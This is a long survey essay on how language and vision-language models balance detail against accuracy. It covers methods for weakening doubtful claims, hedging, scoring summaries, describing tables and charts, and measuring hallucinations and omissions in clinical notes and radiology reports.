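Suppose a model gives an animal a 70% chance of being a beagle, 15% a basset hound, 12% a dog that isn't a hound and 3% some other animal. Then "a hound" has an 85% chance of being true and "a dog" 97%. If the model may only make claims that are at least 80% likely to be true, it can't say "beagle" but can still say "hound".

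The price is information. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, measure the information in a claim $c$ by how many possibilities it rules out:

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of all things of the relevant kind and $E_c$ is the subset that fits the claim. The public database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of its information, while deleting it keeps none.

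The same formula could work for photographs. In an imaginary collection of 10,000, the scores might be:

| Phrase | Photographs it fits | Information |
|---|---|---|
| A beagle | 10 | 0.75 |
| A dog | 100 | 0.50 |
| An animal | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| A pleasant scene | 6,000 | 0.06 |

The measure does not account for what the reader wants to know, and Wikidata's counts are incomplete. On 500 claims, scores from Wikidata correlated at 0.75 with scores an AI model derived from web research.

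### Labels and answers at several levels of detail

Researchers who work on image labels have long had to decide how to mark an answer that is right but too broad. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, place both the model's answer and the correct label on a tree of categories. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that lies on the correct path, and hierarchical recall is the share of the correct path that the answer reaches. If the correct path is animal, mammal, dog, beagle, the scores are:

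| Answer | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Dog | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Poodle | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Animal | 1/1 | 1/4 |

If an image shows a dog of another breed, a right-or-wrong score would give both "dog" and "poodle" zero. Hierarchical scoring gives them equal recall but lowers precision only for "poodle". Ordinary text-similarity scores are a poor substitute. None of the nine measures that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tried had a rank correlation above 0.35 with hierarchical precision.

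People adjust their level of detail to what they know. A parent gives a child's full date of birth, while someone asked about a celebrity may offer only the decade. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, use this example to argue that language models should do the same. When they asked ChatGPT for the economist Mark Bils's date of birth, it gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958.

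Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and has a language model state what the answers have in common. They tested it on 12,452 questions, each with an average of about three correct answers at different levels of detail. Google's PaLM 2-M normally got about half of the questions wrong. Both DRAG and an instruction that allowed "I don't know" reduced the error rate to 35–37%. With DRAG, the model declined to answer 7% of the questions, compared with 20% under the "I don't know" instruction, and gave a correct but broader answer to 20%, compared with 5%.

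Yona and colleagues also point out that broad answers are easier to guess. A model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name without knowing anything about the person. In the same way, a model might guess "a dog" from a lead and a bowl.

### How Selective Abstraction works

Goren and colleagues extend the idea to long answers with a method called Selective Abstraction:

1. The model writes a draft and splits it into claims.
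2. It states its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a threshold, it writes a series of weaker versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe", and states its confidence in each.
4. A program keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or deletes the claim if there isn't one.
5. The model combines the surviving claims into a new text.

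This is how it might treat four claims about the beagle photograph at a threshold of 80%:

| Draft claim | Confidence | Weaker versions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball lies on the floor | 90% | not needed | unchanged |
| The dog is a beagle | 70% | a hound (85%), a dog (97%) | "a hound" |
| Two books are on the table | 55% | some books (88%) | "some books" |
| Slippers lie by the ball | 25% | footwear (28%), some object (35%) | deleted |

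The last row shows the method's main limit, which is that weakening a description helps only when the model has a detail of a real object wrong. If the model has invented an object by the ball, every weaker version that still describes an object there is also false.

The model seems able to write the weaker versions reliably. The researchers checked 582 steps by hand, and in 96% of them the new claim was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

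### Weakening compared with deleting

The researchers tested five language models on 183 requests for biographies (the FactScore benchmark) and 76 questions on many subjects (LongFact). The models answered from memory, and an AI agent checked each claim against Wikipedia. The researchers mainly compared their method with a version that deletes doubtful claims instead of weakening them.

Raising the threshold lowers both the error rate and retention, the share of the draft's information that survives, which Goren and colleagues call "coverage". Plotting the error rate against retention gives a *risk-coverage curve*. The area under the curve summarizes the error rate across all thresholds, so a smaller area is better. A method that had a 10% error rate at every level of retention from 0 to 100% would have an area of 0.10. The table shows areas multiplied by 100, over the range of retention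 that both methods reach.

| Model | Biographies: delete | Weaken | Reduction | LongFact: delete | Weaken | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 36% | 13.99 | 12.50 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26% | 36.42 | 28.99 | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 17% | 32.38 | 27.86 | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14% | 15.79 | 14.02 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10% | 30.27 | 27.26 | 10% |

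Weakening did better in all ten comparisons. The paper's figure for the largest improvement, 35.61%, is a relative reduction in area, from 11.64 to 7.49. It doesn't mean that 36 fewer claims in every hundred were false.

Working claim by claim also helped. When the researchers instead asked each model to revise its whole answer by removing or weakening doubtful parts, the error rate for biographies was on average 11 points higher at the same retention. Writing an ordered series of weaker versions helped less, reducing the area by 7% for biographies and 8% for LongFact compared with letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim once.

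A strict threshold can still remove most of a text's information. In gpt-oss-20b's biography of the film director George Cukor, 70% of the claims were unsupported. A threshold of 98 reduced this to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, and one remaining sentence describes Cukor at the end of his life as "an older adult".

Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 judge whether 100 edited answers were more useful than the originals. It chose the edited answer in 58 cases and the original in 21, with 21 ties. Among GPT-5.2's answers, however, it chose the original 12 times and the edited answer only three times. GPT-5.2 had the largest relative improvement in the table, but its drafts had relatively few errors to remove, so the lost detail often mattered more. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with GPT-5.6's majority verdict on 25.

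### How far to weaken a claim

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) derives weaker versions of a claim from the model's own uncertainty. It treats a claim as a commitment to a set of possible worlds. A weaker claim allows more worlds, and silence allows all of them. The system samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning. It then builds progressively larger sets by starting with the most common answer and adding similar ones, so a set that starts with "2020" might add "2019" before "2016". A language model writes a claim that covers each set, such as "between 2019 and 2020".

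As in conformal filtering, labelled questions determine how large the set must be to meet an accuracy target. Accuracy rose as the claims became broader, and stayed within the guaranteed range on both question sets tested.

The accuracy score doesn't penalise vagueness, so a system can raise its score by making vaguer claims. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims at a requested level of confidence. It sensibly changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "in the year 1994". When a higher level of confidence was requested, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which tells the reader almost nothing.

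*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does penalise lost detail. Its method checks each claim against the available evidence, then keeps it, replaces it with one broader version or omits it. A supported claim earns 1 point, or 0.6 if it is the broader version; an omission earns 0, and an unsupported claim loses 1. These are the results for GPT-5.4's answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. The number of claims replaced with a broader version is calculated from the paper's other figures.

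| Method | Claims kept | Of which weakened | Precision | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 0 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 0 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Weaken or delete, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | about 2,100 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Weaken or delete, tuned thresholds | 11,085 | about 260 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Weakening beat deletion by only 0.011 points per claim because the tuned version weakened just 2% of the claims and kept almost exactly as many unchanged as deletion did. If both methods kept the same claims, weakening added about 260 broader ones, about 17 of which were unsupported. It would then have beaten deletion even if a broader claim had earned 0.1 points instead of 0.6.

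The fixed thresholds gave the highest precision, but they weakened so many claims that the score fell well below that of simple deletion. A system therefore needs to tune its thresholds on examples, or it may remove detail that the evidence supports.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduce *calibration-aware generation*, which trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer that drops or softens the unreliable content. On five benchmarks, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score from 61.5 to 71.8 and Qwen3-14B's from 67.5 to 73.1. Training Qwen3-14B instead to refuse questions it was likely to get wrong lowered its score to 44.2.

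The trained Qwen models' answers were also 56% to 63% shorter. The score is an F1 that combines precision with the number of correct claims, counted only up to a target number. A long draft can therefore lose correct detail above that target without affecting the score.

### What changes when the source is an image

The tests of all four methods used factual text, usually with the model answering from memory. Photographs differ in at least two ways. First, many errors in captions are invented objects, which weakening a claim can't correct. Second, the best confidence score may be different. In Goren and colleagues' test of gpt-oss-120b, stated confidence ranked a correct claim above an incorrect one in 74% of pairs. The probability of "true" when the model judged its own claim did so in only 35%, worse than chance. For image descriptions, the similar probability of "yes" was the best of the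 scores that Atabuzzaman and colleagues compared, so a developer would have to choose the score again.

Some evidence comes from tests on single image labels. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the main object in photographs of flowers, food and pets. Its answers were often too vague, such as "dog" for a Samoyed. Telling it to be specific raised the share of answers that matched the label from 38% to 49%, but also raised the share of wrong answers from 15.4% to 16.8%.

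The model could often do better. The best of 64 attempts was wrong for only 1.6% of the photographs and at least as specific as the label for 74%. Choosing the best attempt requires knowing the right answer, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses.

The researchers then trained the model on bird photographs with different rewards and tested it on the flowers, food and pets again:

| Reward | As specific as the label, or more | Correct but broader | Wrong |
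|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 40% | 44% | 15.4% |
| Credit only for the specific answer | 57% | 21% | 21.5% |
| Partial credit for broader answers | 65% | 23% | 12.6% |
| Credit for matching the model's best attempt | 69% | 16% | 15.2% |

Giving broader answers no credit produced the most errors, for the same reason that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, and giving them partial credit produced the fewest. The last row is the researchers' own method, SpeciaRL, which rewards "dog" only if none of the model's ten attempts at that photograph gave a more specific correct answer. This made the answers much more specific with almost no increase in errors here, but on photographs of cars and aircraft, wrong answers rose from 8% to 14.5%.

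A vision-language model may need to become more specific about some things and less specific about others. A system that can only make claims less specific would correct "beagle" to "hound", but it would never replace "dog" with "Samoyed", even when the model could recognize the breed.

### "A dog", "possibly a beagle" and "a pleasant scene"

A cautious description can use three kinds of wording that are easy to confuse:

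| Wording | What it tells the reader | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker: "a dog" | A definite fact with less detail | Check that it's true, then give credit for the information it contains |
| Hedged: "possibly a beagle" | A specific guess that may be wrong | Compare the stated doubt with how often such guesses are right |
| Empty: "a pleasant scene" | Almost nothing | Give no credit, because it fits most photographs |

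A less specific answer is best when the reader can use it as it stands. Someone who wants to know what is on the sofa can act on "a dog" without judging how far to trust the description. Such an answer is less helpful when it leaves out the detail the reader asked for. For example, "a box of tablets" doesn't help a blind reader choose a medicine. It would be better for the model to add that the name is unreadable, so that the reader knows to take another photograph.

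A hedge is more useful when the reader can check the guess or already knows something relevant. A reader whose friend owns a beagle may be able to identify the dog from "possibly a beagle." But words like "possibly" and "likely" have no fixed meaning. Jiang and colleagues add that even "an 80% chance" is ambiguous, because it may describe the model's confidence rather than how often it is right.

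A model can also combine a general claim with a hedged, more specific one. "A dog, possibly a beagle" gives the reader a fact to rely on and a guess to check, and the fact remains true if the guess is wrong. Much of what models write at the ends of long captions is empty wording that provides neither a fact nor a guess.

Precision can't distinguish these cases, because "a dog" and "a pleasant scene" both count as correct. Adding a measure of information solves this, as the imaginary photograph collection shows. Hedges need separate treatment. *ALOHa* has its language model mark uncertain objects with "possibly", and notes that earlier metrics treat "an apple or an orange" as a claim that both are present. If the image showed a single piece of fruit, those metrics would count at least one of the two as a hallucination.

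One way to score a hedge is to give it a fixed probability and use the squared error. Suppose "probably" means 80%. A hedged claim then costs $0.2^2 = 0.04$ if it is right and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if it is wrong, while a flat statement costs 0 or 1. For a claim with probability $p$ of being true, hedging has the lower expected cost when

$$0.04p + 0.64(1-p) < 1-p$$

which is true when $p$ is below 90%. The model would do best to hedge a claim it holds at 80% and to state one it holds at 95% outright. A penalty on a list of hedging words can't make that distinction.

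Scores that measure how well a whole text matches an image are also a poor guide to how specific a description should be. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that models like CLIP often score a correct one-word label below a detailed caption that is wrong. A developer who used such a score to choose between "a dog" and a detailed description of a poodle could end up with the poodle description even if the dog was another breed.

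## Does the same trade-off appear in summaries, tables, charts and medical reports?

The same trade-off between detail and accuracy appears when models summarise documents, describe data or write medical notes, but the mix of errors differs from that in image captions. In several studies of clinical notes, omissions were more common than hallucinations. As with captions, a better model or prompt can reduce both.

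### Three scores for a document summary

A summary has to be short, so it can fail by including true but unimportant material. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, therefore use three scores. They start with a list of *key facts*, which are short sentences that each state one important thing in the document. People write the list if possible, and otherwise a language model does. A language model then checks each sentence of the summary for errors and matches the key facts to the sentences that state them:

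$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{summary sentences without errors}}{\text{all summary sentences}}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts in the summary}}{\text{all key facts}}, \qquad \text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{summary sentences that state a key fact}}{\text{all summary sentences}}$$

Faithfulness is sentence-level precision, the share of a summary's sentences that are accurate. Conciseness falls when the summary contains padding. Completeness measures how many of the key facts the summary covers, and it is the only one of the three measures that penalises omissions.

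In the paper's example, one of a summary's three sentences is free of errors (33% faithfulness), two state key facts (67% conciseness), and the summary covers three of the four key facts (75% completeness). Since only one sentence is free of errors, at least one of the two that state key facts must contain an error, so a partly false sentence can raise the completeness score.

The method's scores match human scores most closely on faithfulness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation with human scores for individual summaries was 0.83 for faithfulness, 0.69 for completeness and 0.51 for conciseness. When GPT-4 also wrote the key facts, the correlation fell to 0.57 for completeness and 0.44 for conciseness. People and models evidently disagree more about which parts of a document are important than about what the document contains.

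### How models trade the three scores

Song and colleagues scored eight models' summaries of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries were the most faithful, GPT-4-turbo's the most complete and GPT-4o's the most concise. GPT-4o's summaries were less faithful and less complete than those of the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

*SAUCE* (2026) tested four models on conversations translated into English from four languages. In this test, GPT-4o was the most faithful but covered less than Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. DeepSeek-R1 covered the most, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it covered less but was more faithful than DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o's rank for faithfulness therefore depends on the material and the scoring method, but no model came first on every score in either test. Developers have released stronger models since.

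Better models can still score higher on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared eight summarisers on six kinds of text in English and Chinese. Commercial models generally did better than open ones on all three measures. Every model's summaries were less complete in Chinese, but conciseness barely changed on average, so a model can lose coverage without much change in conciseness.

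Completeness and conciseness conflict most directly when space is limited. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) trained models to favour either one on request. Their training also rewards matching the requested ratio between the two scores, because the sum alone doesn't show how they are balanced.

To test the result, five people compared pairs of summaries with equal numbers of sentences and chose the more complete one. On average, their choices matched the requested setting 85% of the time. SummLlama, which other researchers had trained for overall quality, stayed concise even when the prompt asked for completeness, apparently because that training had already fixed the balance between the two.

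### Stopping a model from winning with an evasive answer

FACTS Grounding v2, which Cheng and colleagues present alongside FACTS Multimodal, tests answers based on a document. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check the response. The whole response counts as inaccurate if it contains even one claim that the document doesn't support.

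That rule alone would reward responses that say almost nothing. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The reply is grounded but doesn't explain the fall. The judges therefore also decide whether each response sufficiently addresses the request. If it doesn't, they call it "ineligible" and it counts as inaccurate.

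The eligibility test requires a minimum level of detail, but answers earn no credit for exceeding it. The benchmark therefore favours the shortest adequate answer, which may suit a specific question better than a request for a full summary.

These are some of the scores:

| Model | Grounded and eligible |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
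| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The paper doesn't report how many responses failed for being ungrounded and how many for being evasive, so the table can't show which failure is more common for each model. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both score below their predecessors, so newer models aren't always better.

The judges' mistakes also limit how high a model can score. Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had already checked. The published rates imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses but wrongly rejected 69 of the 252 grounded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly rejected 42. If the judges make mistakes at the same rates on the benchmark, a model that never made an ungrounded claim would score only about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score.

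### Selecting from a table

A program can easily list every cell in a table, but the resulting description is no more useful than the table itself. A table of monthly sales in five regions for one year has 60 figures and 1,770 possible pairs to compare, and a reader may want only one or two of those comparisons. The writer has to select the figures that matter and often has to calculate something from them.

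Calculation adds a kind of error that matching numbers can't detect. Suppose a table shows sales of 40 in January and 60 in June:

| Statement | Are all its numbers in the table? | Is it grounded? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales rose from 40 to 60 | yes | yes |
| Sales doubled, from 40 to 60 | yes | no |
| Sales rose by 50% | no | yes |
| Sales rose from 40 to 60 because of the new advertisements | yes | no |

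A checker that only looked for the numbers would be wrong about the last three statements. It would need to do the arithmetic for the second and third. For the fourth, it would need to recognise that the table contains no causes.

A calculated figure can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool in Taiwanese hospitals that sometimes gave an average body temperature not found in the patient's record. Such an average can hide a high fever, as when readings of 36.8, 37.0 and 39.6 °C average 37.8 °C. The developers tightened the prompt and had nurses confirm every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. They now display the vital signs directly and use the model for narrative text, where it seemed more reliable.

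### PARENT: scoring text against the table

Researchers usually scored early systems for describing tables by how much their wording overlapped with a reference description. Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, noticed that many references contain information that isn't in the table, so a model could lose points for keeping to what the table contains. Their metric, PARENT, compares short runs of words in the model's description with both the table and the reference.

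*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains how the metric measures precision and recall. For precision, a run of words counts as correct if the reference contains it or the table supports it. For recall, the metric checks for content that the reference contains and the table supports.

Suppose a table lists a painter's name, year of birth and home town, and the reference gives the name and year but adds that she is Portuguese. PARENT gives these results:

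- A description that omits "Portuguese" loses no recall, because the table doesn't support that word.
- A description that adds the home town loses no precision, even though the reference lacks it.
- A description that says "Portuguese" loses no precision either, because the word is in the reference. It is still a hallucination if the table is the only source.

PARENT-T, a later version, removes the third problem by using only the table. But its recall then rises as the text mentions more of the table, which rewards recitation. *ToTTo* (2020) instead highlights the table cells that the model should describe, and its version of PARENT gives extra recall only for those cells. This works when someone has already decided which cells matter.

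None of these versions is well suited to calculated claims. They check short runs of words, so they could credit the figures in "sales doubled, from 40 to 60" without checking whether 60 is twice 40.

### Charts

To describe a chart, a model must also read the values from an image. VisText, a dataset of 12,441 charts, separates captions that describe a chart's structure, such as its type, title and axes, from captions that describe its statistics, trends and patterns. Writing the second kind requires choosing what to report and often calculating it.

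*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) includes a caption of the second kind, which Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote for a chart of the number of casinos in the United States. Gemini correctly wrote that the number rose from just over 400 in 2000 to over 500 in 2018, but it added reasons for the growth and the economic effects of tribal casinos, neither of which the chart showed.

Newer models still make mistakes on charts. In DetailVerifyBench, which uses difficult images, 41% of Gemini 3 Pro's chart captions contained an error.

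Judging chart captions automatically is also difficult. Laskar and colleagues tested 13 small open models as judges, and LLaVA-Critic-7B did best. On pairs of captions about trends, its choices matched those of a larger LLaVA-Critic model 85% of the time but matched GPT-4o's only 69%. The higher figure may partly reflect tendencies that the two LLaVA-Critic models share. Neither figure measures agreement with people.

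### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. The model wrote notes for the same 25 consultations under each of 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. The doctors marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The rates per note below are calculated from the paper's totals.

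| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Share that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they caused over three times as many major errors. The share of relevant sentences that the notes omitted must be higher than the 3.45% omission rate, because that rate also counts greetings and other sentences that don't belong in a note in its total.

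The choice of unit also explains some of the disagreement between studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in medical summaries. The 1.47% is the share of sentences that contained a hallucination. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one.

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted errors per summary. They had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits:

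| | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 370 words | 235 words |
| Summaries with invented information | 64% | 42% |
| Summaries that contradicted the note | 36% | 10% |
| Summaries with a relevant omission | 50% | 47% |

GPT-4 wrote much shorter summaries and improved on all three counts, though it barely reduced omissions. About 15 of its 48 inventions filled gaps that the researchers had created by removing identifying details from the notes.

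One emergency physician rated the potential harm of each of GPT-4's errors from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Omissions averaged 0.67, inventions 0.42 and contradictions 0.70. On average, omissions were rated more harmful than inventions and contradictions taken together, which averaged about 0.47. But the worst single error, rated 6, was an invention in which GPT-4 attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Two omissions were rated 4. In one, GPT-4 left out that staff had activated the emergency stroke response, and in the other it left out a patient's eye pressure.

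Other evaluations also found omissions. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, reports that 6.8% of the AI summaries scored low on completeness because they omitted information rather than invented it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot with GPT-4o, clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%.

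### Prompts that improve or worsen both

Asgari and colleagues changed the prompt and workflow between rounds, and hallucinations and omissions often moved in the same direction. These are the counts for three of the versions, each tested on 25 notes:

| Version | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
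| Extracting facts before writing | 25 | 47 | 188 |

In the revised prompt, the researchers told the model to include important negative findings, preserve quantities and write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a condition's status. They also removed a warning that every decision was "life or death". They made all these changes at once, so it is unclear which change helped.

Extracting facts before writing the note made all the results worse. The model wrote the note from the extracted facts, so anything lost or distorted during extraction carried over into the note. Splitting text into claims is still useful for checking a caption.

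A trade-off did appear when the researchers compared the revised prompt with their original baseline. Omissions fell but hallucinations rose slightly, though most of the additional hallucinations were minor.

### Why omissions are harder to find

A reader can check a false claim against the source, but Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. They test whether a summary depends on a chosen fact by altering that fact in the source. After they adjusted for changes in wording, their score separated omitted facts from covered ones only somewhat better than chance on 80 matched pairs of summaries (0.59 to 0.62, where chance is 0.5).

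Even with a reliable test, someone has to decide which facts to look for. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) bases this choice on summaries written by clinicians. Using 5,000 hospital admissions with an average of about 580 sentences of notes each, the researchers trained a model to predict which sentences a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new admission, the system selects the 100 highest-scoring sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them.

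Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance. Just under half of the first system's suggestions were therefore false alarms, and the count could miss omissions lower on its list. Because this system learns from what clinicians wrote, it may also learn to overlook what they habitually left out.

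Which details matter also depends on the reader. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of patients' records. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations five times. The tool used the same prompt for emergency and primary care, although the two specialties need different details. It also used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, which could read only a few notes at a time, so a current model might omit less. The comments were voluntary, and physicians could have missed errors of either kind.

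### Radiology reports and RadFact

A radiology report describes an image, so it combines the difficulties of a caption and a clinical note. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, introduced a metric called RadFact that checks a model's report against a radiologist's in both directions. A language model decides whether each sentence in one report follows from the other:

$$\text{logical precision} = \frac{\text{model's sentences that follow from the radiologist's report}}{\text{all the model's sentences}}$$

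$$\text{logical recall} = \frac{\text{radiologist's sentences that follow from the model's report}}{\text{all the radiologist's sentences}}$$

Suppose the two reports of a chest X-ray are:

| Radiologist | Model |
|---|---|
| There is a small amount of fluid around the left lung. | There is fluid around a lung. |
| The heart is enlarged. | A rib is broken. |
| There is no collapsed lung. | There is no collapsed lung. |

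The model's first and third sentences follow from the radiologist's report, so precision is 2/3. Only the radiologist's third sentence follows from the model's report, so recall is 1/3. Checking both directions handles vague statements well. "Fluid around a lung" is true, so it counts toward precision, but it omits the side and the amount, so it doesn't count toward recall.

MAIRA-2, a model for chest X-rays, had 71% precision and 68% recall on IU-Xray, a dataset it wasn't trained on. On PadChest, which was part of its training data, it had 57% precision and 49% recall. PadChest lacks the section explaining why the doctor ordered the X-ray, and its reports have a different style, so the scores partly reflect how each dataset was written.

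RadFact also counts a correct finding as false if the radiologist left it out. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, radiologists' reports from an emergency department had a median of five words, while the models' reports ranged from 10 words to 275 for MedGemma. RadFact would count most of a 275-word report as false when comparing it with a five-word one, even if every statement were true.

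Models and radiologists both seem to miss findings more often than they report false ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review, cites a large study in which readers rated chest X-ray reports. The readers identified missed findings in 18.5% of ratings for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. They identified false findings in 11.3% of ratings for AI reports and 9.7% for radiologists' reports. The count printed beside the 11.3% doesn't match it, so that figure is less certain.

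Studies also separate the two errors differently. If a model calls an enlarged heart normal, it has both missed a finding and made a false claim. *RadRef* (2026) counts this as a false finding, while *CRIMSON* (2026) counts it as a missing one because only reported abnormalities can be false findings under its definition. The same report could therefore seem to contain a hallucination in one study and an omission in the other.

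### When is a missed finding worse than a false one?

RadFact gives every sentence equal weight, even though missing a collapsed lung can be fatal and falsely reporting one may lead only to another scan. Added findings are often harmless. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers inserted errors into reports and intended all of them to be clinically significant, but radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations insignificant.

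Some metrics therefore weight errors by their consequences. *Beyond Report Imitation* (2026) scores ultrasound reports with a weight of 0.40 for missed findings, 0.35 for wrong ones and 0.25 for unsupported additions. *CRIMSON* penalises a wrong description of severity only if it could affect treatment, such as confusing "small" with "large" but not with "tiny".

No single set of weights suits every use. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the medical AI company Harrison.ai, proposes giving urgent findings the most weight in emergency triage. For cancer follow-up, it proposes giving more weight to precise descriptions of findings and comparisons with earlier scans. Wrongly reporting that a tumour has grown could lead a doctor to stop a treatment that is working, which may do more harm than omitting a minor finding.

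The weights can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose each reads 1,000 X-rays. System A misses one serious finding and reports 50 false ones, while system B misses four and reports five false ones:

| Harm from a missed finding | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times that of a false finding | 100 | 205 |
| Equal to that of a false finding | 51 | 9 |

System A is better in the first case and system B in the second. Whether a model should report a doubtful finding also depends on whether the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, but here leaving it out can be the most harmful option.

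The risk from each kind of error also depends on who reads the model's draft and what they can check it against. A radiologist who has the image open can delete a false finding, but nothing in the draft points to a missed one. A doctor who reads a discharge summary without the full record may not challenge a false diagnosis. Conformal filters such as ConfLVLM, which Li and colleagues also tested on radiology reports and documents, can remove a false diagnosis but can't restore a missed finding.

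### What differs between sources

| Source | Can its full content be listed? | Can a program or model check the claims? | Who is harmed by errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | No, the possible details are almost endless | Only with a judge model that can see the image | Often the reader, such as a blind person who acts on the description |
| Document | Yes, but people disagree about what matters | Mostly, by comparing text with text | A reader who uses the summary instead of the document |
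| Table | Yes for the cells, but the possible calculations are far more numerous | Yes for figures and arithmetic, no for causes | Anyone affected by a decision based on the data |
| Chart | Only if the underlying data is available | As for a table if the data is available, otherwise as for a photograph | As for a table |
| Consultation or patient record | Yes, but it can run to hundreds of sentences | Mostly for false claims, much less for omissions | The patient |
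| Medical scan | No | Only against another report, a further test or an expert's reading | The patient |

A program can list every cell in a table and find the ones a description omits, which makes coverage easier to calculate. But most of those omissions are deliberate, so the list doesn't determine what the description should include. For a photograph or a scan, even the list of what could be included depends on who examined the image.

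The last column affects who should set the balance between errors and omissions. A blind person using a photo description can decide how much risk of error to accept for more detail. A patient usually has no say in how cautious a note-writing model is and may never read the note, so the hospital has to choose for the patient.
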